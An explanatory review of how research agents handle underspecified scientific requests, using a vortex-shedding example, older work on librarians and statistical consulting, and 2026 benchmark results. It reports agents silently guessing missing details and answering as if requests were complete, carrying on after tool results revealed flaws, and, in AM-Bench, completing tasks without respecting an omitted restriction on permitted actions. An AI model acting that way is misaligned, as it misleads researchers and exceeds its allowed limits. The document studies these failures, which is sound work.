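# Inferring researchers' intent from underspecified scientific requests

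## What do scientists leave out of a request, and why?

A research agent is an AI system that carries out research over many steps, including searching the literature, writing and running code, setting up experiments or simulations, and writing up the results. One common type, the deep research agent, plans a chain of searches, reads what it retrieves and returns a long report with citations. Scientists direct these systems in ordinary language, often in a sentence or two that rarely covers everything the work depends on. The agent has to supply the rest, and to do that well it has to infer the scientist's intent, which is the task the scientist would recognise as the one they meant, including its purpose, standards and priorities.

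A request is underspecified when it leaves open something the result depends on, so that several different tasks would fit its words. Omitting the colour of a plot doesn't make a request underspecified, because the result doesn't depend on it. The problem is older than AI. Reference librarians, statisticians who advise other scientists, and laboratories trying to copy one another's experiments all encountered it decades ago, and their accounts are still the best explanation of why it happens.

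### One request, several answers

Suppose an engineer types "simulate the flow past this cylinder and tell me whether it sheds vortices" and attaches a drawing of a rod, 1 mm across, standing in a channel of water. The water may close up smoothly behind the rod, or it may roll into whirls that break away from alternate sides, which is vortex shedding. Whether shedding occurs depends mostly on the Reynolds number, Re = UD/ν, where U is the speed of the stream, D the diameter of the cylinder and ν the fluid's kinematic viscosity (about 10⁻⁶ m²/s for water). For a long cylinder in an open stream, shedding begins near Re = 47. The rod has a steady wake at 2 cm/s (Re = 20), but at 10 cm/s (Re = 100) it sheds vortices at about sixteen cycles a second. Because the engineer gave no speed, a correct simulation could produce either answer.

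Somasekharan, Lin and colleagues (2026) built the benchmark *SCICONVBENCH* on incomplete simulation problems. They use this same flow to warn that an agent that never clarifies the Reynolds number may simulate a plausible flow in the wrong regime. They list nine things that a fully specified task in computational science includes: objective, geometry, governing physics, material properties, boundary conditions, initial conditions, numerical controls, outputs, and tool-specific settings.

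Going down that list for the rod turns up more gaps. Channel walls close to the rod delay the onset of shedding, so a rod that sheds at Re = 60 in open water may not do so in a narrow channel. A solver that computes only steady solutions shows no vortices at any speed. A model that computes half the channel to save time and assumes the other half mirrors it also shows none, because shedding breaks that symmetry. A run that starts from a perfectly symmetric flow may end before any disturbance has time to grow. Each of these can give the same result as a stream too slow to shed vortices.

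### Goal, standard and priority

The speed and the walls are facts about the apparatus, and the engineer could measure them. Other gaps concern what the engineer wants.

The goal is the question to answer and its scope. The engineer may want to know whether the rod sheds at today's flow rate, or at any rate the pump can reach. *Deconstructing Statistical Questions* (Hand, 1994) gives the example of a trial comparing radiotherapy alone with radiotherapy after 30 days on a sensitising drug. Patients receiving radiotherapy alone could start at once, as they would in a clinic, or wait 30 days untreated so that the two groups differ only in the drug. The first design is pragmatic and shows which treatment a doctor should choose, while the second is explanatory and isolates the drug's effect. Both are legitimate ways to "compare these two treatments", but the answer to one question may not help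 with the other.

An implicit quality standard is a condition that the work must meet to satisfy the scientist but that the request does not state. Many specialists in fluid simulation would distrust a verdict on the rod from a single computational mesh and would expect a second run on a finer one, but nobody writes this down for a colleague. Competent groups can also hold different standards. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, the sociologist Harry Collins (2001) found this when he followed physicists at Glasgow who were trying to repeat a Russian measurement of the quality factor, or Q, of sapphire crystals. Q expresses how slowly a vibration in the crystal dies away. The Glasgow group would run the experiment for a morning, get the same figure several times and be inclined to accept it. Their visitor from Moscow would go on for days, changing the set-up by tiny amounts,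 before he believed such a figure. His caution was justified because most faults in this experiment drain energy from the crystal and lower the reading, so repeated agreement may show only that the same fault is present every time. A request to measure a crystal's Q would therefore have meant a morning's work in one laboratory and a week's in the other.

An unstated priority is a trade-off the scientist would make in a particular way but has not mentioned, such as speed against certainty. The Moscow visitor, for example, halved the time spent pumping air out of the chamber before each run, accepted a vacuum ten or a hundred times poorer, and saved the best vacuum for the final measurement. The engineer asking about the rod may prefer a rough answer in ten minutes to a careful one tomorrow, or may fear a wrong "no" far more than a wrong "yes" because vortices could snap the rod. People cannot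 always state such preferences. Hand notes that researchers can find it extremely difficult to say how serious one kind of misclassification is compared with another, even when the whole analysis depends on it.

The goal of a trial can also determine which errors matter most. Hand points out that in a pragmatic trial, declaring a winner between two equally good treatments does no harm, because patients do as well on either. The error to avoid is choosing the worse treatment. In an explanatory trial, however, falsely claiming a difference does matter. An assistant who gets the goal wrong will therefore tolerate the wrong errors and recruit the wrong number of patients.

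### Missing, ambiguous or contradictory

The engineer's request leaves out the speed. If the engineer had written "at a Reynolds number of 30", the information would be present but ambiguous, because some authors compute the number from the cylinder's radius instead of its diameter. A Reynolds number of 30 based on diameter gives a steady wake, but 30 based on radius is 60 based on diameter, which is high enough for the rod to shed vortices. If the engineer had specified water at 10 cm/s, a 1 mm rod and a Reynolds number of 20, the request would contradict itself, because water flowing past a 1 mm rod at that speed gives a Reynolds number of 100.

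Some of these faults are harder to spot than others. A reader notices a missing item only if they know what should be there. Anyone who does the arithmetic can find a contradiction, but cannot tell from the arithmetic alone which figure is wrong. Ambiguity is probably the easiest to overlook, because each reader sees one meaning and has no reason to look for another.

Hand describes a dispute in psychiatry between two teams who used the same data on women in south-east London to ask whether a severe life event and the lack of an intimate relationship "interact" in bringing on depression. Among women without such a relationship, 32% of those who had been through a severe event became depressed, against 3% of the others. Among women with one, the figures were 11% and 1%. The first team subtracted, got differences of 29 and 10 points, and reported an interaction. The second team divided, got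 ratios of 10.7 and 11.0, and reported none. Both calculations were correct, but the teams meant different things by "interact". This became clear only when the two analyses were compared, a check that a scientist with a single assistant does not normally have.

### Why the information is missing

In 1968 Robert Taylor, in *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries*, described what happens to a question before a librarian hears it. He distinguished four levels of need, which shade into one another:

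- The visceral need is real but unexpressed, perhaps only a vague dissatisfaction. The engineer has stopped trusting the readings from a sensor.
- The conscious need is a rambling description in the person's own head: the signal gets noisy at higher flow, and maybe the rod is moving.
- The formalized need is a rational statement of the question. Does the wake push on the rod at a frequency close to the rod's own?
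- The compromised need is the question as the person finally puts it, recast to suit what the system can deliver. Simulation software computes wakes, so the engineer asks whether the cylinder sheds vortices.

A correct "yes" to the last question does not answer the question before it. The engineer needed a frequency, and no one mentioned the stiffness of the rod.

Taylor's librarians had many such stories. A request for a copy of *Aviation Week* grew into work on a company proposal about commercial aviation, and a question about whether a certain place existed became a search on rat repellents. A precise request can therefore still be incomplete. Taylor thought that people ask very specific questions partly to avoid showing their ignorance. The librarians tried to establish five things: the subject, the inquirer's purpose, the inquirer's background, how the question mapped onto the library's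 files, and what kind of answer the inquirer would accept. Taylor judged the purpose to be probably the most critical, because people who cannot define what they want can often explain why they need it. The kind of answer the inquirer would accept is close to the implicit standards and priorities above, since needing an answer in 30 minutes, for example, determines much about its form. The four-level scheme is persuasive, but Taylor based it and these observations on long taped interviews with experienced librarians and had no counts to offer.

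Belkin, Oddy and Brooks (1982), in *ASK for Information Retrieval*, hypothesized that a person looks for information after noticing an anomaly in what they know, which leaves their knowledge inadequate for the problem in front of them. They called this an anomalous state of knowledge. To specify exactly what would resolve it, the person would need the knowledge they lack. An engineer who has never heard that walls delay shedding cannot think to mention the walls. Belkin and colleagues therefore proposed that a retrieval system should ask for two or three paragraphs about the problem, instead of a statement of the information required, and should allow for the need to change as results come in. They accepted that some people know precisely what they want, but in their design study they judged that only two of 35 participants had needs suited to ordinary matching of a query against documents.

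Scientists often leave out technical terms for the same reason. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied how junior researchers reworded their queries to a deep research agent and found that first attempts commonly lacked scope, technical terms or preferences about the answer. For example, someone who writes "pain relievers" because they don't know the term "non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs" has also asked about paracetamol and opioids.

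Experts also leave things out, so ignorance cannot be the whole explanation. In *Errors of the Third Kind in Statistical Consulting*, the statistician A. W. Kimball (1957) gave four reasons why a researcher might tell a consultant too little. The researcher may think the consultant does not know the subject well enough to follow a full explanation. The researcher's own ideas may still be unclear, and a mathematician might only confuse matters. A researcher who knows a little statistics may feel able to frame the question alone. Or the researcher may not want to take up the consultant's time. Any of these could also apply to someone typing a request to an agent, though the last is perhaps the least likely.

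Kimball called this outcome an error of the third kind, meaning the right answer to the wrong problem. (The first two kinds, in hypothesis testing, are finding an effect that is not there and missing one that is.) In one of his cases, a researcher telephoned a statistician friend to ask how to test whether two correlations were equal. The friend named a standard method, which was correct for the question as asked. When the two met at a seminar much later, it came out that both correlations involved a shared variable measured on the same subjects, so they were not independent and the method did not apply.

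In another case, an engineer brought a list of 19 particle sizes, said that his method could not detect anything smaller than the last, and asked how to estimate the mean and variance. The busy statistician handed him a paper on truncated distributions. But the engineer had let particles settle in a liquid and measured the percentage larger than each size. The timing of his readings fixed the sizes in advance, so they were not a sample. The mistake surfaced only because one of the engineer's calculated values fell far outside a table in the paper. Kimball inferred that people hear about such errors only when somebody corrects them, so his cases cannot show how common the errors are.

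Kimball blamed the consultant more than the client. Almost four decades later, Hand held both responsible and observed that researchers often set out to compare two averages only because a statistician or a textbook suggested it. They had not fully specified their goal, so they adopted the helper's customary comparison and then mistook it for their own question.

Scientists could not have included some of what they leave out of a request. Collins defines tacit knowledge as knowledge or abilities that scientists can pass on through personal contact but cannot, or have not, set out in formulae, diagrams or instructions. He sorts it into five kinds. The first is concealed, because of rivalry or a journal's page limits. The second goes unsaid because of mismatched salience, where one party does not realise that the other needs telling and the other does not know what to ask. The third can only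 be shown, such as the right amount of grease on the thread that holds a sapphire crystal. The fourth is unrecognised, such as a habit that matters although nobody knows it does. The fifth covers abilities such as speaking grammatically, which people do without knowing how.

A well-aimed question can repair mismatched salience, but it cannot draw out a habit that the scientist does not know matters, and it can draw out a false standard. Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, traced how British laboratories learned to build a new type of gas laser, and he met nobody who had managed it from written sources alone. They learned by visiting, telephoning or exchanging staff with a laboratory that already had one. Yet the laboratories that supplied the know-how did not fully understand their own device. One gave out equations for the shape of the electrodes and implied that they had to be machined very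 exactly, and a group that tried to comply found the job impossible. Another group filed the shapes roughly from templates, an American laboratory used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. This is an extreme case, because the hardware was at the edge of what anyone could build. A simulation leaves its settings in files that others can read, but the files may not include the reasons for choosing them.

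### Ask, state an assumption, or guess

An agent or colleague who receives the engineer's request has three options, the first of which is to ask questions. The engineer can answer "How fast is the water moving?" in a minute, and the answer fills the largest gap in the request. Questions about mesh or boundary conditions may get no useful reply if Belkin and colleagues are right, but asking "What will you do with the answer?" could lead the engineer to mention the trembling rod.

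The second option is to state an assumption and proceed. The agent reports that it assumed a flow speed of 10 cm/s and distant walls, that the rod then sheds vortices at about sixteen cycles a second, and that it would shed none below roughly 5 cm/s. An engineer whose pump delivers 2 cm/s sees the mismatch immediately. But this protects engineers only against assumptions whose importance they can recognise, and they may skip a line about a symmetry condition.

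The third is to make a silent assumption, that is, to guess without saying so. Sometimes this does no harm. Hand notes that a researcher who cannot choose between comparing means and comparing medians need not choose if the distributions are symmetric, since the two hypotheses are then equivalent. Sometimes the guess is right, but Somasekharan and colleagues still score a correct specification separately when the agent reached it without raising the gap with the user. The distinction matters to the engineer, who cannot tell from the reply whether the agent guessed correctly. If the pump runs at 2 cm/s and the agent silently assumes 10, it answers with a confident "yes", and the engineer starts stiffening the rod against vortices that do not exist.

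## What does a research agent do with an incomplete request?

Deep research agents mostly guess what an incomplete request leaves out. They seldom ask about the gap and only sometimes mention an assumption, so their reports usually read as though the request had been complete. The most direct evidence is an experiment by Wen and colleagues, who identified what junior researchers omit from their queries, deleted the same kinds of detail from benchmark questions, and measured the effect on the agents' searches and answers.

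### What three researchers added

The logs come from three junior researchers, in electrical engineering, computer science and construction science. For two weeks they put questions from their own work to the public demo of an agent called DR Tulu. Wen and colleagues asked them to compare each answer with what they had expected and, if it fell short, to reword the query until they were satisfied. The demo didn't support follow-up messages, so each query had to be self-contained, and the last one included everything the researcher had found they needed to specify.

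This produced 203 pairs of first and final queries. In 176 of them, the final query added information missing from the first. Of those 176 first queries, 45% lacked scope (a period, place, population or domain), 37% lacked precise terminology, and 33% lacked preferences, such as the criteria for a comparison or the format of the answer. About a fifth lacked more than one of these.

Three people using one agent are a very small sample, and one persistent participant could have shifted these percentages considerably. The participants also shared only questions that DR Tulu had failed to answer satisfactorily at the first attempt, so the figures describe how people repaired failed queries, not how often requests are incomplete. The logs include only what people eventually typed, and would miss a standard that a researcher held as firmly as Collins's visitor from Moscow did but never put into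 words.

### Deleting one kind of detail at a time

The experiment starts from complete questions. One asks about the advantages and risks of nebulized tranexamic acid, an inhaled drug that helps blood to clot, for bleeding after a tonsillectomy. GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrote each question in up to four ways: without its scope (in this example, the operation), with general words in place of its technical terms, without its stated preferences, and with all three changes at once. Two of the researchers checked the rewrites and corrected those that read oddly or did not properly obscure a term.

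The questions came from ResearchQA, ScholarQA-Bench and DeepResearch Bench, three benchmarks that call for long, open-ended answers. Rewriting the questions produced 1,922 incomplete queries, of which 477 lacked scope, 409 lacked terms, 150 lacked preferences and 886 lacked every detail that could be removed.

Wen and colleagues then ran three agents on the complete and incomplete versions, with at most 15 tool calls per query. DR Tulu-8B and Tongyi DeepResearch are fairly small models (8 and 30 billion parameters) trained specifically for deep research. The third was GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, with the same search and browsing tools as DR Tulu.

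Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, graded the answers with each benchmark's rubric, a list of separate criteria. It graded both answers against the complete query, even though one of them came from a run that never saw that query. For a complete query q and a version qᵣ with one kind of detail removed, the effect is

Δᵣ = E[ S(a(qᵣ); q) − S(a(q); q) ]

Here a(·) is the agent's answer, S(a; q) is its score against the complete query, and E is the average over all queries that contained the kind of detail in question. An excellent report on the wrong kind of bleeding scores badly because it doesn't answer the complete query. The agent, its tools and its budget are the same on both sides, so a negative Δᵣ reflects what the agent failed to infer about the original need.

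The realism of the rewrites is less certain. Wen and colleagues put the three researchers' final queries through the same process and asked GPT-4o to tell the results from the researchers' real first attempts. It was right 58% of the time in one round and 54% in another, little better than chance. But the fully stripped version omits more than most of the researchers' first attempts did, since only a fifth of the incomplete ones lacked more than one kind of detail. The versions with only one kind of detail removed are probably a better guide to ordinary use.

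### Well-sourced answers to another question

The table gives the average rubric scores, where 1 would mean that the answers met every criterion.

| Benchmark | Agent | Complete query | Preferences removed | Scope removed | Terms blurred | All removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchQA | DR Tulu-8B | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| ResearchQA | GPT-5.4 with tools | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
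| ResearchQA | Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| ScholarQA-Bench | DR Tulu-8B | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| ScholarQA-Bench | GPT-5.4 with tools | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| ScholarQA-Bench | Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| DeepResearch Bench | DR Tulu-8B | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| DeepResearch Bench | GPT-5.4 with tools | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
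| DeepResearch Bench | Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.26 |

Removing every kind of detail at once lowered the agents' scores by 28% to 65%. The single deletions lowered scores less, though subtracting across a row only approximates their effect, because each single-deletion column covers only the queries that contained the relevant detail. Removing scope and blurring terms each lowered the score significantly in seven of the nine rows, and removing preferences did so in four.

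Wen and colleagues add that agents with higher scores on complete queries generally lose more points when queries omit details. Their results only partly support this. On ResearchQA, all three agents lose 60–65% of their scores, so the larger point losses simply reflect higher starting scores. On ScholarQA-Bench, GPT-5.4 has the highest score on complete queries but loses the least.

Citation precision, the share of cited documents that support the claims they are cited for, held up much better than rubric scores. With everything stripped out, it went from 50.5% to 50.9% for DR Tulu and from 70.9% to 68.8% for GPT-5.4, and neither change was statistically significant. A scientist who checks a report by following its references would find them about as sound as before, even if the report answers a different question.

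This contrast rests on less data than the rubric scores do. Wen and colleagues could not measure citation precision for Tongyi DeepResearch, which does not cite explicitly, or on ResearchQA, where the scores fell furthest. The measure also ignores claims that have no citation. Although DR Tulu's citations were as sound as before, about half of them failed to support their claims even when the query was complete.

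The damage from an omission varies a lot from one query to the next, and it seems to be small when the most obvious reading of the shortened query is the one the person meant. Four of DR Tulu's answers illustrate this. Without the word "tonsillectomy" in one query, the agent wrote largely about people coughing up blood from the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. When a question about *Duddingtonia flagrans*, a fungus that traps tiny worms in nets, became a question about "a fungus", the agent brought in other worm-trapping species and even the structures of mushrooms, and its score fell from 0.75 to 0.25. But it kept its perfect score on a question about methotrexate for moderate-to-severe eczema when the words about severity were removed, because its answer covered severe disease anyway. In the fourth query, sodium hydroxide became "a base" and zeolite became "a mineral adsorbent",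 but DR Tulu still discussed sodium hydroxide and zeolites, and its score rose.

The small effect of removing preferences is harder to interpret. Only 27 ResearchQA queries had any preferences to remove, so a real loss could easily fail to reach statistical significance. The grading may also hide some of the effect. In *What Happens During Autonomous Deep Research After the User Steps Away?*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents pairs of briefs that differed in one fact about the user. They scored how clearly the agents' work differed in the expected direction, from 0 for no difference to 1 for complete separation. Search requests scored 0.15 and final recommendations 0.83. They caution that the two scores do not share a calibrated scale, but the gap is wide. If a user's preferences mostly affect the final recommendations, leaving them out should change the answer but hardly change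 the search. A rubric made up mainly of facts to cover could easily miss that change in the answer.

### How the searches changed

Wen and colleagues also traced each word of each search to its earliest possible source among the user's query, earlier searches, and documents the agent had already retrieved. They attribute words found in none of these to what the model learned in training. When the query lacked scope or terms, a smaller share of the search words came from the user, and in most comparisons a larger share had no visible source. Removing preferences made no significant difference.

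Some of this shift is an artefact of the method. Suppose an agent searches for "sodium hydroxide" in both versions of the zeolite question. Those words count as the user's when the query is complete, but as untraced when the query says only "a base". The measure is good evidence that the model's own priors fill in the missing details, but it does not distinguish lucky guesses from bad ones.

Other measures don't have this problem. Wen and colleagues classified each step from one search to the next as narrowing the topic, broadening it, moving sideways to another aspect, or repeating it. For the tonsillectomy question, going from "tranexamic acid bleeding" to "tranexamic acid bleeding after surgery in children" would be narrowing, and then going on to nosebleeds would be moving sideways. With everything stripped out of the request, all three agents narrowed less and moved sideways more. Their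 first and last searches were also further apart in meaning.

The agents also retrieved more new documents, but they made less use of them to refine later searches. A person new to a field often starts with a vague search, learns the right vocabulary from the first few papers, and searches again with those words. DR Tulu and Tongyi DeepResearch did this less with stripped queries than with complete ones, as a smaller share of their new search terms came from documents they had already retrieved.

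Wen and colleagues suggest that this broad, shallow searching may explain the lower scores. The experiment can't confirm this, because a vague query could cause both the searching and the lower scores. They also suggest that developers could watch for untraced words as a sign that a query is incomplete, but they did not test this.

### Unaware, assume or ask

Wen and colleagues sorted the agents' responses to incomplete queries into three groups: *ask* (ask a question instead of answering), *assume* (state an assumption and proceed) and *unaware* (answer with no sign of having noticed a gap). These roughly match the three ways of handling the engineer's request about the rod. GPT-5.4 mini assigned the labels based on the agents' recorded reasoning and final answers. On a sample of 192 responses, its labels matched human ones almost perfectly (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement,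 was 0.92).

"Unaware" was the most common label for every agent. Even when all the details were removed from the query, it applied, depending on the benchmark, to 80–93% of Tongyi DeepResearch's runs, 48–87% of DR Tulu's and 55–74% of GPT-5.4's. DR Tulu and Tongyi DeepResearch asked a question in at most 2% of these runs. GPT-5.4 asked in 13–18% of them, but almost never did when only scope or preferences were missing. The agents were not told that a query might be incomplete, and DR Tulu cannot hold a conversation, so its low rate of questions is unsurprising.

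Stated assumptions were concentrated in one benchmark. When all the removable details were missing from the query, DR Tulu stated an assumption in 51% of its runs on DeepResearch Bench but in only 13% on each of the other two benchmarks. Even when only preferences were missing, the rate on DeepResearch Bench was 38%. Wen and colleagues report rates by benchmark only for incomplete queries, so DeepResearch Bench's questions may prompt some of these statements whether or not anything is missing.

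In three of the four conditions, runs in which the agent stated an assumption lost more of their score than unaware runs did. Wen and colleagues suggest that this is because the two groups contain different queries. If a query has only a mild gap, the agent picks a plausible reading without noticing that it has made a choice. The agent is more likely to notice when the query could mean many things, but it is then also more likely to choose wrongly.

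This seems the most likely explanation. Nobody assigned runs to state or omit an assumption, so the comparison is weak evidence of how stating one affects an answer. The concentration in DeepResearch Bench also makes the comparison harder to interpret, but the mix of benchmarks is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because proportional losses on fully stripped queries were smaller on DeepResearch Bench than on ResearchQA. An agent that sees several readings may also divide its report among them and leave less room for the right one. In the answer about "a fungus", the agent said it would cover two kinds of system, and neither was a full treatment of *Duddingtonia flagrans*. A better test would give one agent the same incomplete queries twice, with and without an instruction to state its assumptions.

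The rubric also gives no credit for the main benefit of stating an assumption, which is that a reader can spot a wrong guess as soon as the report arrives.

More recent models differ widely in this habit. *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) profiled 18 of them on 86 everyday tasks with a simulated user who could answer questions. The larger GPT and Claude models tended to state their assumptions, while Qwen's and Google's models often filled gaps without saying so. The paper's labels for handling missing information also distinguish behaviours that the three-way scheme combines or omits, such as answering and asking at the same time, or silently dropping the part of the task that depended on the missing detail. The results suggest that the large share of unaware runs in the deep research experiment depends partly on which models were tested, although *AgentHabit* did not use research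 tasks.

### Recognising a gap without asking about it

The label "unaware" may be too strong. It means that an agent gave no sign of noticing a gap, but a model can often point out an ambiguity when asked to look for one. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten models on 1,000 short factual questions. Of these, 575 were ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?", which has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films. Each model answered the questions and, in a separate test, judged whether they were ambiguous.

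When asked to judge whether questions were ambiguous, nine of the ten models flagged between 55% and 80% of the ambiguous ones, while GPT-4 flagged 15%. When asked to answer them, no model asked for clarification on more than 5%. GPT-4.1 flagged 76% as ambiguous but asked for clarification on 0.3%.

Those figures overstate how well the models recognised ambiguity, because the models also flagged many clear questions. GPT-4.1 called 52% of the clear ones ambiguous. Claude 3.5 Sonnet separated the two kinds best, flagging 55% of the ambiguous questions and 30% of the clear ones, while Qwen2.5-14B barely distinguished them, flagging 70% and 68%. A model that asked for clarification whenever it flagged a question would often interrupt people unnecessarily. The prompt for the answering task also called for a direct answer, which gave the models little reason to ask. The better models still recognised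 ambiguity more often than they asked about it, but the gap is smaller than the difference between 76% and 0.3%.

When Su and Cardie supplied relevant Wikipedia passages along with the question, the models asked for clarification even less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from asking on 2.3% of ambiguous questions to 0.3%. They suggest that supporting text acts as a cue that the question is answerable. A deep research agent gathers a lot of supporting text, so the same effect could occur there, though nobody has shown it. The models also cited scope as the source of an ambiguity much less often than people did, and scope was what the three junior researchers had most often left out. Su and Cardie's results come from older models and trivia-like questions, and may not carry over to current agents.

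Su and Cardie blame training that rewards answers people rate as helpful but does not reward expressing uncertainty. That is plausible, but they did not test it. There is better evidence that models contain some information about whether a question is incomplete, even when they answer it anyway. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of six open models to detect questions with missing information. Classifiers trained on one set of maths problems and tested on another scored a random incomplete problem above a random complete one 77% to 97% of the time (AUROC 0.77 to 0.97), compared with 50% by chance. Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, found a similar signal for maths and code questions that have no valid answer, such as the cotangent of −540°.

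The finding was weaker in conversations, where a user reveals the task bit by bit, because a classifier that only counted the user's words did as well as one that read the model's internal activity. When Kamiński and colleagues used the internal signal to trigger a clarifying question, the questions came at sensible moments but did not reliably improve the final result. They attributed most of the remaining shortfall to how the models used the replies.

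It is also unclear whether missing information or ambiguity is harder to notice. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) argues that missing information is harder, because an ambiguous request contains its competing readings, while an absent fact leaves no trace. Scores from newer agents suggest the opposite. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 263 pairs of office-type tasks, each with one sound version and one containing a single flaw that should make the agent refuse or ask. Across 17 models, the agents handled both versions correctly in about 51% of pairs when the flaw was a missing parameter, and in about 39% when it was an ambiguous action. They stopped or asked far more often than the models in the trivia test did, perhaps because a tool call with an empty field cannot go ahead. Some flaws, such as conflicting records, could be discovered only during the work.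 In 74% of the failures on those tasks, the agent had already received a tool result that revealed the flaw but carried on.

Whether an agent asks for clarification depends on the model and also on its harness, the software that feeds the model its context and carries out its tool calls. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran the same five models in four harnesses. On incomplete versions of 48 terminal and workflow tasks, the models asked for clarification in 8.5–10.7% of runs in three of the harnesses and in 26.6% in the fourth. They rarely asked when the unclear item was a restriction on what they were allowed to do. When such a restriction was left out entirely, they completed 77.5% of the runs, about as many as with full instructions, and none of those completed runs respected it. An incomplete research question doesn't force an agent to stop either. Without the word "tonsillectomy",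 DR Tulu could still find papers on tranexamic acid and write a report.

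## Can an agent turn an incomplete scientific problem into a well-posed one?

When a model is prompted to look for gaps and can question the user, it usually notices contradictions but still misses much of what the request leaves out. Somasekharan and colleagues measured this with SCICONVBENCH, a benchmark of 1,142 cases in fluid mechanics, solid mechanics, materials science and partial differential equations (PDEs). Half of the requests lack information and half contradict themselves. The model questions the user and then writes out the full task. It never runs a simulation, so its score depends only on how well it specifies the problem.

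### The nine parts of a task

The table applies the benchmark's nine-part specification to the engineer's question about the rod. The last column is one reasonable completion among many.

| Part | What the request gives | A possible completion |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Does the rod shed vortices? | Does it shed them at today's flow rate? |
| Geometry | A rod 1 mm across, in a channel | A channel 20 mm wide, simulated at full width |
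| Governing model | Nothing | Unsteady, incompressible, laminar flow in two dimensions |
| Properties | Water | Water at 20 °C, ν = 10⁻⁶ m²/s |
| Boundary conditions | Nothing | Inflow at 10 cm/s, no slip at the rod and walls |
| Initial conditions | Nothing | A uniform stream with a small sideways disturbance |
| Numerical controls | Nothing | Time steps of 0.1 ms, and a second run on a finer mesh |
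| Outputs | A yes or no | The sideways force on the rod over five seconds, and its frequency |
| Tool settings | Nothing | The solver, its version and its convergence tolerance |

The Reynolds number has no row of its own because it depends on the geometry, the properties and the boundary conditions. A gap in any of those three rows can put the simulation in the wrong regime. Specifying "water" without a temperature leaves such a gap, because warm water is less viscous. At 3 cm/s, the rod's Reynolds number is 30 in water at 20 °C, which gives a steady wake, but about 54 at 50 °C, which is enough for vortex shedding.

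Somasekharan and colleagues built each case by taking a complete task from a source such as a textbook or an existing benchmark, then deleting details or inserting conflicting ones by hand. The resulting request is x = T_z(y*), where y* is the complete task and z lists each altered part and whether it is missing or in conflict. Because z is known, a grader can check whether the model dealt with every alteration.

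A different expert then reviewed the altered request. After a pilot, the team removed cases that were too trivial or that every model solved well. Removing them makes the benchmark better at distinguishing models, but its scores don't measure how often models fail on ordinary requests.

### Questions, answers and three outcomes

The model has eleven turns and may ask one question per turn, which is enough to ask about every planted problem (there are at most ten) and then write the specification. A user simulator (Claude Sonnet 4.6) plays the requester and answers from the hidden complete task. If the task doesn't cover a question, the simulator tells the model to make a reasonable assumption. The conversation ends when the model declares the task complete or runs out of turns.

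Gemini 2.5 Pro then grades the result on three yes-or-no checks. R is 1 if the final specification settles every planted problem. I is 1 if it preserves the task the user intended. G is 1 if every planted problem came up in the conversation, as a question or an explicit warning. These give three rates, each averaged over cases:

- final resolution = R × I
- conversation-grounded resolution = R × I × G
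- silent resolution = R × I × (1 − G)

Suppose the engineer's hidden specification has water flowing at 10 cm/s, and the speed is the only thing missing from the request. An agent that asks for the speed and writes down 10 cm/s achieves a grounded resolution. If it asks only about the channel but still writes 10 cm/s, the resolution is silent. Both count towards final resolution. An agent that writes 2 cm/s has not resolved the missing speed, even if it asked sensible questions.

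One of the benchmark's alloy problems shows a grounded resolution. The user wants to know what fraction of an alloy containing 30% metal B solidifies as a eutectic, the fine mixture of two phases that forms last. Gemini 2.5 Pro asked for the compositions of the eutectic (40% B) and the phase that solidifies first (12% B). These values were enough to calculate the answer, (30 − 12)/(40 − 12) = 0.643. Both depend on the alloy, so the model could not have used general defaults instead of asking.

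Contradictory requests call for a different kind of question. One request was for the depth of water after a hydraulic jump, where a fast, shallow stream suddenly becomes deep and slow. The model was told to use Bernoulli's equation, which assumes no energy is lost, but a jump loses a lot of energy to turbulence. For the stream in the request, 0.4 m deep and moving at 6 m/s, Bernoulli's equation gives a depth of about 2.17 m, while the correct momentum balance gives 1.53 m. Gemini 2.5 Pro pointed out the conflict, and the simulated user agreed to switch methods.

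A human expert scored that conversation as grounded, but GPT-5.2, an alternative judge, did not. Across 80 conversations that the expert also scored, three model judges each agreed with the expert 87.5% of the time about final resolution, but only 71–76% about grounding. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the assistant in all 80, so this comparison can't show whether Gemini, the main judge, scores its own conversations more favourably than other models'.

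### Contradictions are easier than omissions

The table gives the percentage of cases that each model resolved through the conversation. The averages weight the four fields equally.

| Request | Model | Fluids | Solids | Materials | PDEs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | GPT-5.2 | 28.5 | 38.2 | 66.2 | 72.1 | 51.3 |
| Incomplete | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.9 | 27.6 | 52.3 | 63.9 | 39.4 |
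| Incomplete | GPT-OSS-120B | 18.5 | 23.7 | 47.7 | 57.4 | 36.8 |
| Incomplete | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.2 | 20.2 | 46.2 | 57.4 | 34.3 |
| Incomplete | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.2 | 43.4 | 48.5 | 14.8 | 33.0 |
| Contradictory | GPT-5.2 | 51.0 | 72.4 | 47.1 | 42.5 | 53.3 |
| Contradictory | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.2 | 91.8 | 61.5 | 86.3 | 76.2 |
| Contradictory | GPT-OSS-120B | 17.4 | 25.3 | 21.8 | 63.0 | 31.9 |
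| Contradictory | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.8 | 78.2 | 52.3 | 71.2 | 61.9 |
| Contradictory | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46.5 | 59.4 | 52.3 | 0.0 | 39.6 |

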